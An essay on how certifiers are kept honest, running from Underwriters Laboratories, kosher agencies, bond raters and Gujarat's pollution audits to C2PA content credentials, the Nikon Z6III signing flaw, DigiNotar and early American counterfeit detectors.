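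Insurers made the label valuable by requiring UL-approved materials in the buildings they covered. Many cities wrote UL's standards into their building codes, and shoppers came to look for the label. This gave manufacturers good reason to pay for tests, and in 1916 UL gave up the insurers' funding and began to rely entirely on manufacturers' fees.

This created an obvious temptation to please the manufacturers. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, forbade staff to accept gifts, and rotated inspectors between routes in larger regions. Its test results also needed approval from councils of insurers, government engineers and others with no commercial interest in the devices under review. The insurers were probably the most important safeguard, because they lost money through UL's mistakes and knew enough to trace them, which has been true of few certifiers' users. After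 a fire they looked for products that UL should not have passed, and they told UL and one another what they found.

It is hard to say how many fires UL prevented. Scott Gabriel Knowles's history, on which Lytton relies, credits UL with leading a new safety profession that made materials and appliances less dangerous, but this is a broad assessment of a period in which much else changed. Ross Cheit, who studied private safety standards of the 1970s and 1980s, thought most of them reasonable and found that the bad ones were more often too strict than too lax. He also thought UL was highly reliable in checking that products met those standards. Some manufacturers complained that UL set its standards high to favour their competitors, which is a risk with any certifier whose mark a firm can hardly do without.

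### Kosher supervision

In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 per cent of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the figure between 50 and 65 per cent. In the Old World, Jewish communal councils had legal power to decide who could slaughter and sell kosher meat. American communities had no such power, and anyone who disliked a rabbi's ruling could join another synagogue. Government inspectors were too few to police the trade. By the late 1930s the city had six and the state ten, for 18,000 kosher food establishments.

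Lytton attributes the recovery partly to a change in what people ate. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision from the slaughterhouse to the shop, which makes each cut expensive. A butcher who bought ordinary meat and charged the kosher price could keep the difference. A factory needs only an initial inspection and then weekly to yearly visits. If the visits cost $1,000 and the factory makes 100,000 tins, supervision adds one cent to each tin, so the owner gains almost nothing by cheating.

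The Orthodox Union (OU), an association of synagogues, was the first to build a large business certifying kosher food. Its competitors were mostly individual rabbis who took fees directly from the companies they supervised, often to supplement a small salary. Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the OU's certification service in 1950, had companies pay the central office, which paid its rabbis a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. Rosenberg also persuaded food companies that kosher customers, though few, were concentrated in the big cities where shelf space mattered most. According to a manager at Duncan Hines, sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40 per cent within two months of certification. The OU certified 184 products in 1945 and more than 2,500 in 1970.

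Fixed salaries protected individual rabbis from pressure, but the OU as a whole still depended on fees from the companies it judged. Lytton describes two groups with reasons to watch it. The first is other certifiers. An agency that certifies ice cream relies on whoever certified its vanilla extract, and has to withdraw its approval if that certifier was careless. The second is religious Jews, who make up roughly 8 per cent of America's 12 million kosher consumers. Many of them read ingredient lists, ring the agencies' hotlines when something looks wrong, and tell their friends. The rabbis live among these consumers, and also regard it as a grave sin to cause another Jew to eat forbidden food.

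The agencies depended on one another but still competed for clients. The Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System* recounts a scandal over vinegar certified by an agency called the OK. Competing agencies suggested to the OK's clients that they switch certifiers, and the OK's head, Berel Levy, accused them of exploiting the scandal for money. Rivals who can win clients by exposing errors will look for them, though they may also exaggerate them.

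Recent figures are encouraging. The OU certifies half a million products a year, investigates about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol, and takes action in about 50. Between 2005 and 2010 New York State inspected nearly 900 factories more than 3,700 times and found four violations. But the OU's figures count only the problems it learns of, and the state's cover factories, where fraud is least profitable. Lytton makes a persuasive case that the system works, but these figures can't be compared with the 1925 estimates, which were for meat, to measure how much fraud it removed.

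### The slow recognition of certification marks

Parliament backed the silver marks. In the United States, organisations that vouched for other people's goods struggled to get the trademark protection that manufacturers had. Federal law did not provide for certification marks until the Lanham Act of 1946, although Britain had done so in 1905 and several American states even earlier.

Unions were the most active users of such marks. A label on a cigar box certified that union members had made the cigars, and in 1888 labelled cigars sold for $3 more per thousand. *A Case of Prejudice?* (Duguid, 2012) shows that some of the early Californian labels certified the race of the workers. Such a label could be accurate even though the standard it certified was wrong. In 1870 Chinese workers made up 91.5 per cent of San Francisco's cigar workforce and earned on average 55 per cent of white men's wages,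 and white workers used labels to turn customers against them. At the height of a campaign against prison labour, one league still accepted prison-made shoes if they carried a "white labor" certificate.

When unions sued people who copied their labels, some courts refused to help. In 1889 the cigar makers lost a case in Minnesota because trademark law protected a trader's business, and a union had no goods to sell. In 1891 a Pennsylvania court refused relief because it held that people guilty of improper conduct could not ask for it. Duguid has found no privately owned racist label that was refused protection for the same reason. Some unions got around the problem by having a member who owned a business go to court, since judges would protect the label for him.

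By 1900 ten states allowed associations to register marks. Duguid shows that the commissioners who prepared the federal law of 1905 knew this. They also knew that international agreements called for similar protection, but the law left such marks out. They had consulted manufacturers, retail druggists and the American Bar Association, none of whom was likely to support the union label. Duguid therefore suspects that the omission was due to hostility to unions rather than oversight, though the evidence for that motive is circumstantial.

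### Grades in restaurant windows

Certification improves goods only if buyers notice the result and sellers know that buyers notice. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but diners seldom saw the scores. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that diners' choices began to depend on hygiene. Revenue rose 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell 1 per cent at those with a C.

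Their best-known finding was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data, added illnesses that doctors must report by law, and concluded that the finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen as the outbreak faded, even without the cards.

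In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original comparison but reported that the decline was large only relative to central and northern California, and statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The Southern California comparison would understate the cards' effect if they had also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner, but a regional outbreak that was ending anyway would produce the same pattern, so the health benefit is unproven.

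There is better evidence that restaurants and diners responded. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start of the scheme to 83 per cent in 2003, though some of that improvement may have come from inspectors who were reluctant to deny a restaurant an A by a single point now that the point was worth money.

### When the certified party pays

A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents and holes in the roof. Companies usually choose and pay their own private auditors, so an auditor who reports such problems may lose the client.

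Bond investors once paid for ratings themselves. From 1909 John Moody sold them printed ratings of railway bonds, much as Bradstreet sold wholesalers its ratings of storekeepers. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a rating manual without paying for it. The mercantile agencies had put a lock on their book to prevent much the same thing.

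*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, a 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, examined the four years when issuers already paid Moody's but investors still paid Standard & Poor's. During that time, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once issuers paid both agencies, Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since the earlier ones may have been too harsh.

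There is less doubt about the mortgage securities that the agencies rated before the 2008 financial crisis. A commission appointed by Congress found that 83 per cent of those that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Issuers could shop around for the best rating, and a few banks supplied much of the agencies' business. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted for a system in which a board would assign raters to issuers. The final law required a study instead, and issuers still choose their raters.

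### An experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and a regulator tried a system of that kind on pollution audits. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

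*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system, in which auditors were assigned at random and received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund the researchers had raised. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the reports matched these repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

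Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants audited under the old system. The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 73 per cent of these plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and that only 7 per cent were above it. The engineers found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Auditors seem to have routinely made up readings just under the limit, which satisfied the client without looking too good.

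Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully for the plants they were randomly assigned to, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the law barely changed. This makes sense because an honest report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or had its power cut off in fewer than one in ten cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases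 above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. The researchers argue that the changes need one another, because auditors could simply pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and plants could still choose a lenient auditor if repeat tests were the only change. They estimated the benefit at about $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but called these numbers far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and the engineers who check them to start colluding.

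Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that Duflo helped to found, describes software that picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules in August that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits that the company itself assigns. If those clauses let companies choose their auditors in practice, the rules will lose much of what made the experiment work.

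### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s, shoppers were nervous about giving their details to websites, and the U.S. Federal Trade Commission hoped that private seals would make regulation unnecessary. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged approved sites up to $7,999 a year to display its seal. Microsoft and eBay displayed it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites certified by TRUSTe with other sites, using about half a million of the most popular websites. He judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to sites with new email addresses to measure the spam they received, and installed the sites' downloads on test computers to check for spyware. Of the certified sites, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

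A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to carry it. In this sample, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites had a seal (about 17 in every 10,000), compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (about 38 in every 10,000). Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to be certified, so a careful shopper would have treated the seal as a warning. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

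The explanation is adverse selection. A site with a good name gained little from the seal, while a dubious one gained respectability it could not get otherwise. TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep dubious sites out. It relied largely on sites' own statements, and at one point it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and decided that none of them required a site to change anything. The early members were mostly reputable and gave the seal a good reputation, which later members drew on and weakened. Edelman found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

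TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes condemned innocent sites. It also said that two of the four worst sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third had appeared on its member list by mistake. Edelman conceded that SiteAdvisor did not test TRUSTe's rules, and he disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But users probably took the seal as a promise about spam and spyware, whatever the rules covered. SiteAdvisor's errors would explain the gap only if they affected certified sites more often than similar uncertified ones.

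Later events supported his suspicion of lax checking. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that it had skipped its promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases.

Edelman proposed that certifiers should pay for their worst mistakes and publish the complaints they receive. The closest to a tested alternative was the privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about firms. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, and staff examined their practices in detail. Only three of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. That number is too small to show that certified sites were safer than average, but the seal at least did not attract the worst sites.

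The bureau had issued only 631 of these seals when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites wanted one. TRUSTe's seal was easier to get, and most shoppers could not tell the two apart. Food companies accept the OU's inspections because some of their customers would not buy food without its symbol.

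## Who vouches for the signers of digital content

Shoppers learned little from TRUSTe's seal because the company did not carefully check the websites it approved. The tick beside a signed photograph also depends on C2PA to approve the camera or software that signs it, and on a certificate issuer to confirm who makes that camera or software. Even if either is careless, the signature will still pass every mathematical test.

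### How a product gets a certificate

C2PA's trust list began as an unofficial list that the coalition kept for itself. In June 2025 the coalition opened a conformance programme to vet the products that create Content Credentials, the tools that check them, and the companies that issue certificates.

Suppose a company makes a camera app. It signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits documents explaining how the app creates and stores its keys and prevents misuse, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. If C2PA is satisfied, it adds the app to a public list and gives the company a letter of conformance, which the company takes to an issuer on the trust list. One issuer, SSL.com, explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it then checks the company's business registration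 and contact details and confirms which product will do the signing.

The certificate also records one of two assurance levels, which show how far people can rely on the product to sign only what it should. Level 1 is fairly flexible. Level 2 requires hardware that protects the signing key, and live evidence from the device. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phones reached Level 2. A security chip in the phone creates the key, and the phone sends Google's issuing service proof of which app asked for the key, whether the phone is genuine, and how recently its software was updated. Google issues a certificate only if the proof is valid.

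Checks on the design of a product are weaker. Scott Perry, who helped set up the programme, explained shortly before the launch that applicants would at first assert that they met the requirements, with independent checks to come later. In Trust over IP's summary of his talk, *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), he admits that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". A year later, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that certification still rested largely on what applicants reported, and that nobody examined a product's source code or tested how it worked. Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, inspected factories as well as samples.

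### Who pays and who decides

A company that wants to sign content pays the certificate issuer, and the viewer pays nothing. SSL.com has offered each approved product one free Level 1 certificate a year since June 2026, but refers customers who need Level 2 to its enterprise tier (*Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*). Perry said C2PA also planned to charge fees for the programme. Photographers bear some of the cost, as Sony has begun selling licences for its service to individuals as well as news organisations (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).

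This arrangement worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat until researchers stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. C2PA has one safeguard that Gujarat lacked, which is that issuers may sell trusted certificates only for products C2PA has approved. But the companies that run C2PA also make the products it approves. Its steering committee governs the approval programme, and a task force runs it. Google sits on the committee, issues certificates, and makes phones that use them and an app that displays the results. Sony, which sells cameras, co-chairs the committee.

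Lynch and Hanna argue that issuers have good reason to be strict, because bad actors would undermine the whole system. That is probably true of Google, which has invested heavily in the system. But TRUSTe also had a reputation to protect, and it found it easier to renew certificates than to check them.

C2PA keeps the lists of approved products and certificate issuers, so it can remove a product or an issuer from them. An app that was removed could not get new trusted certificates. The agreements that companies sign provide for mediation and dispute resolution. Photographers do not sign these agreements, so a photographer can lose a credential through the camera maker's fault and have no standing in the dispute.

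C2PA's requirements concern software, keys and certificates, so a news agency can use an approved product to sign a staged photograph without breaking them. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a separate list of verified publishers, including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and AFP. The publishers' certificates protect them against impostors, but these also confirm only who the publisher is. IPTC says the certificates are not a judgement on a publisher's editorial position.

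### When the signer is not on the list

A viewer can upload a picture to Verify, C2PA's checking website. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, Verify shows the owner's name and the time of signing if it recognises the certificate. Otherwise it shows a notice.

Whether a checking tool trusts a signed picture also depends on which list it consults. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026 and is replacing it with an official list that has stricter rules for issuers. C2PA promises that pictures signed under the interim list will always count as valid under the old rules, but SSL.com notes that checking tools no longer have to accept them. A newspaper that adopted credentials early could have older pictures that some tools trust and others do not.

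Goedecke, a software engineer who has written about the standard, counted only 26 certificates on the official list, whereas the lists in web browsers contain well over a hundred.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025. Nikon intended the service mainly for news organisations and for creators who need people to trust their work. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

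The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines two shots into one picture and lets the photographer choose a file on the memory card as the first shot. Horshack inserted a card with a picture from another Z6III that had no certificate. He set the camera to keep the brighter of the two shots at each point and took the second shot with the lens cap on, so the black frame left the other camera's picture unchanged. The Z6III signed it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking tool accepted the signature.

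He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, after converting it into Nikon's raw file format. Photographing a screen leaves traces that an expert might notice, but this was an exact digital copy. The camera signed whatever that mode produced, so he did not need a leaked key or a break in the cryptography.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, so it stopped issuing certificates to more cameras. A camera that already had one could still sign pictures as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service. About two weeks later, Nikon told its users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email's warning that the credentials on users' pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

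Nikon had little choice, since it did not know who else had used the trick. But a photographer who had covered a demonstration that week lost the proof for those pictures, just as any forgers did. Signing a picture again would not restore the proof, because a new signature shows only that the file existed on the later date. An assayer could retest silver if somebody doubted its hallmark, but a photographer cannot go back and photograph the demonstration again.

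### Revocation that the tools ignored

The recall had less effect on Horshack's forged picture of a pug. PetaPixel reported that the commonly used checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it. Golaszewski and colleagues tested the picture again in 2026. Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid and another tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Honest photographers knew from the email to stop relying on their credentials, but a viewer who checked the forgery could still be told that its signature was valid.

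This seems to conflict with the Content Authenticity Initiative's claim, in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, that the conformance programme ensures tools "behave consistently and predictably". Neal Krawetz, who co-wrote the paper reporting the test, has criticised C2PA for years, but anyone can repeat the test with the same file.

C2PA made checking a certificate's status with its issuer optional, partly to protect privacy. If a viewer's tool asks the issuer about a certificate, the issuer learns that somebody is looking at that picture. Tools also judge a certificate by its status at the time of signing. This does not help when somebody later discovers that the camera was already faulty when it signed the picture, because Nikon would have said then that the certificate was good.

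Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that issuers publish complete lists of revoked certificates. A tool could then download the list and search it without telling anyone which picture it was checking. C2PA's specification currently forbids this method. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, included some of their other proposals, but they found that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

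Nikon's authenticity service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after its suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon's competitors have gone ahead with their own systems. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds time-stamps and checks the history of pictures. By December, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* could also check whether the subject was three-dimensional, to detect photographs of a screen.

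### What happened to DigiNotar

Web browsers have relied on lists of trusted certificate issuers since the 1990s. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks that an issuer on its list has certified the site's key. Any issuer on the list can certify almost any address, so one careless issuer puts almost every website at risk.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer whose customers included much of the country's government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and created at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's addresses. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public.

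The false Google certificate was not among those DigiNotar found. In late August a man in Iran complained on a Google help forum that his browser showed a warning when he opened Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers Google's own websites used, and DigiNotar was not on it. Users of other browsers saw no warning. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably connected to Google through the false certificate, and whoever held it could have read those people's email.

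Within days Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from their lists, and browsers began warning visitors to every site it had certified. The Dutch government had to replace its certificates quickly and persuaded Microsoft to delay the update in the Netherlands. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

The threat of removal works because browser makers control what their users see and do not need the issuer's agreement. The threat is harder to carry out against a large issuer. Symantec's certificates secured a large share of the web when Google and Mozilla lost confidence in the company in 2017, so the browsers phased them out over more than a year.

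The nearest equivalent for media is C2PA's power to remove an issuer from its list, or a decision by a platform or phone maker to stop accepting that issuer's signatures. Either would do more harm to honest users than removal does on the web. A website can install a new certificate within minutes and no longer needs the old one, but a news archive might contain a million photographs signed under the removed issuer. C2PA could keep accepting pictures time-stamped before the breach, but only if it knew when the breach began, and DigiNotar took weeks to notice its own.

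Golaszewski and colleagues also found that nothing in the signed part of a credential refers to the time-stamp, so somebody can replace the time-stamp without the tool detecting it. An honest time-stamping service gives only the current time, so the replacement should make an old picture look newer and not the reverse, but somebody could still use it to present a picture of last year's riot as today's.

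### A public log of certificates

After the DigiNotar breach, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which issuers record the certificates they create. Since April 2018, Chrome has rejected new website certificates that aren't logged. An attacker who wants Chrome to accept a fraudulent certificate therefore has to have it logged, where the website's owner can find it.

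Nobody can secretly alter a log afterwards. The log's software hashes each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Changing or deleting any certificate changes the final hash, which anyone can compare with an earlier copy. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes three hashes if the log holds eight certificates and only about 30 if it holds a billion, because the number of hashes to combine halves at each step.

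The logs prevent few mistakes directly, but they make mistakes very hard to hide. In 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec's staff had created a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it was a test and dismissed the employees, but further searches turned up many more unauthorized certificates.

C2PA already publishes the names of approved products and issuers. A log would also list the certificates themselves, so that a camera maker or newspaper could discover certificates issued in its name to somebody else. It would not have exposed the Nikon flaw, because Nikon had properly issued Horshack's certificate to a genuine camera. To find flaws like that, C2PA would need people who test cameras, as Horshack did, and a public record of what they find.

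A log would also fit badly with the way Google protects its customers' privacy. A Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photograph, so nobody can tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Logging all of them would produce billions of entries that no photographer could recognise as their own. C2PA could log only the certificates that companies hold, but a dishonest issuer could then still create false ones for individual cameras without anyone noticing.

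### The blue tick

Certifiers can also damage a mark by changing what it means. Twitter, now X, introduced a blue tick in 2009 for prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. The tick was free and hard for an impostor to get.

On 9 November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began giving the same tick to anyone who paid $7.99 a month, without confirming who they were. Impostors appeared at once. One account with a tick, using the name and logo of the drug maker Eli Lilly, announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise. Others posed as Nintendo, the basketball player LeBron James and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Eli Lilly's shares fell by about 4 per cent the next day, but the fake post may not have been the cause, because shares in some other drug companies fell by a similar amount.

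Anyone who clicked on a tick could see whether the account had paid for it, but few readers did. The fee could not separate honest accounts from impostors because both paid the same, and impostors who wanted only a day's attention got more for their money than most buyers. Twitter stopped the sales within two days. It resumed them in December 2022 with some checks and different colours for companies and governments. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it judged the paid tick deceptive.

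SSL.com's free certificates do not repeat this mistake, because C2PA must still approve the product. The closer parallel is a symbol that covers several different things, since a signature could come from a phone at Level 2, an app at Level 1, or software on the frozen interim list. C2PA requires its approved tools to distinguish between the two lists, but according to a Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), platforms have yet to work out how to display the levels. If every signature gets the same tick, forgers will look for the weakest approved product.

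### Privacy

Kaye and Dixon, writing for the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, worry about what a record might reveal. Their strongest evidence is a warning in C2PA's own assessment of possible harms that a government might issue signing certificates to all its citizens, require journalists to attach their identity to what they publish, and use the records to persecute them. An expert who tried the technology on an election observation mission told Kaye and Dixon that metadata identifying a particular phone could also put its owner at risk.

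The core standard stopped including people's identities in January 2024. A month later, a new group began writing the extension that lets people add them. Under it, a service can collect proofs of identity, such as a driving licence and a social media account, and attach them to a picture. This is voluntary, as supporters point out, but an employer, a platform or a government could require it, and C2PA's technical rules can't prevent that.

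Google avoids collecting the information. Lynch and Hanna explain that a Pixel phone needs no user account to get a certificate and that Google keeps no record of internet addresses that could identify the owner. Together with the separate certificate for each photograph, these practices give photographers about the same anonymity as Apple's shared signature. Other manufacturers are not required to offer as much anonymity.

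Protecting privacy can also weaken the record. The Pixel stored a photograph's location in a part of the file that the signature did not cover, so that people could remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in a Pixel photograph, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without any warning. They note that Google has since adopted some of their suggestions.

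### Who gets left out

Kaye and Dixon observe that a missing record can count against a picture. If a photographer's camera doesn't support the standard, C2PA's design treats this as a break in the picture's history. Most people own cameras that don't support it, and many can't afford a new one.

Another critic, a developer who writes at yumechi.jp, expects trust to gather in a few large authorities, whatever the standard permits. C2PA replies that any issuer that meets its published rules can join the list, as with browsers, and that a checking tool can add other issuers. These are fair answers, but viewers will mostly see whatever their phone or social network shows them, and few will add an issuer by hand.

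The developer's best argument concerns free software such as the image editors GIMP and Krita. A signature is evidence that a particular program made a picture only if the program's signing key is hidden from the user. Anyone can change the code of an open-source program and make it sign a false history, so C2PA would have no reason to trust it, even if its makers are honest.

Google's system partly solves this on phones. The phone's hardware reports which developer released the app, so an open-source app could qualify but an altered copy would not. But the system increases dependence on large firms. In 2025, according to Lynch and Hanna, Android was the only system on which a mobile app could reach Level 2, and Google's issuer requires a version of Android that Google has certified. People who install an independent version, sometimes for more privacy, could not get its certificates.

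## Catching fakes or guaranteeing originals: the case of American banknotes

There are two strategies against forgery. In the first, an issuer marks the genuine article so that people can recognise it, as London's assayers did with silver. C2PA's certificates and trust lists follow this strategy. The second is to examine items for signs that they are fake. For digital media, this is done with detectors, programs that estimate from the content alone whether AI generated or altered it.

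The two strategies burden different people. Marking costs honest makers something on every item, whether or not anyone would have forged it, and it does nothing for items made without the mark. Detection asks nothing of makers and can be tried on anything, including a bystander's video. But the person who receives the item has to check it, every time, and has to keep up with the forgers. A mistake either lets a fake through or condemns somebody's honest work. (A watermark on AI output combines the two, since the maker marks the artificial item and the recipient looks for the mark.)

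Americans relied mainly on detection to protect their paper money until the Civil War, when the federal government began to replace the notes themselves.

### Ten thousand kinds of money

Before the Civil War, most American paper money came from banks chartered by the states. A banknote was a bank's promise to pay the holder gold or silver at its counter, and each bank chose its own designs. According to historian Stephen Mihm's *Accept No Imitations*, published in Commonplace, about 250 corporations issued notes in 1815, and 1,562 banks did so in 1860. By the late 1850s, more than 10,000 kinds of note were in use, with pictures ranging from Archimedes to Santa Claus.

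A shopkeeper who was offered an unfamiliar note had to judge whether the issuing bank could pay. The market handled this fairly well, as brokers bought out-of-town notes at a discount and newspapers printed the rates. Dillistin's *Bank Note Reporters and Counterfeit Detectors* (1949) quotes an English traveller who tried to buy half-dollar gloves in Washington around 1817. The shop wanted 2.5 per cent off his Philadelphia dollar but took a Baltimore dollar at face value, then cut it in two with scissors to give him change.

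Gorton (1996), in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Note Markets*, found that new banks' notes traded at larger discounts than those of established banks. Anyone who bought such a note cheaply could profit by taking it back to the bank for its full value, so new banks had to prove early on that they could pay, and the discount shrank for those that did. An article by AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes his finding that more than half of the bad banks were found out within a year. Bodenhorn (2023), in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, found that notes generally circulated within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them, so most stayed close to people who knew the bank.

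The shopkeeper also had to judge whether the bank had issued the note, and a bank's good record didn't help with that. Some counterfeiters copied real notes. Others altered notes by raising the denomination or replacing the bank's name. Others invented a design, or an entire bank, because few people could be sure that no such note existed. Engravers had learned to copy printing plates perfectly, and counterfeiters could often get copies of genuine plates.

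### The shopkeeper's book

Publishers sold merchants and travellers subscriptions to "counterfeit detectors", periodicals that listed known forgeries and explained how to spot them. These periodicals grew out of newspaper warnings. In one from 1794, two banks told the public that the bank president's signature on a fake note looked as if written in lamp-black and oil.

Counterfeiters could also read these descriptions and correct the published flaws on their next plates. A new forgery could circulate freely until the publishers heard of it. Critics accused some publishers of taking money from banks in return for favourable ratings. Describing the marks of a genuine note was risky too because, as Mihm points out, the most dangerous counterfeit reproduces the feature the public believes nobody can copy.

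The books could also make people doubt good money. PMG's *Counterfeit Capitalism* (2011) recalls a scene from Herman Melville's novel *The Confidence-Man* (1857) in which an old man checks a banknote against his detector. A genuine note should have red marks in the paper and a tiny goose in the picture, but he cannot find the goose. His companion, who is probably a swindler, complains that such books make people suspect good notes and urges him to throw the detector away.

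Poor people seem to have suffered most. An early account of the Secret Service, put online by McDaniel College (2024), reports that fakes passed mainly among the poorer classes, who could not detect them as easily. A merchant had a detector on the counter and handled notes all day, while a labourer might see only the few he was paid with. He could lose money even on sound notes. In 1815 a New York grocer demanded a discount from a wood sawyer on a Schenectady note that was worth its full value in the city.

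### Was one note in three a fake?

The National Archives' *What's in your wallet?* (2010) estimates that one in three notes was fake at the end of the Civil War, and the U.S. Marshals Service gives the same estimate for the 1860s. Fred Reed, a columnist for *Bank Note Reporter*, traced the claim to Secret Service publications and the agency's first chief, William P. Wood. In excerpts in The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), Reed argues that Wood exaggerated the problem he had inherited to excuse his failure to solve it.

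Reed plainly despises Wood, but his explanation of the motive is plausible. Others also guessed high. By Mihm's account, they put the share at a tenth, a quarter or even a half. An estimate from 1862 looks more careful. It put the number of kinds of bogus bill at 5,902, with only 100 of 1,300 banks' issues free of counterfeits. But a design forged once added as much to that total as one forged ten thousand times.

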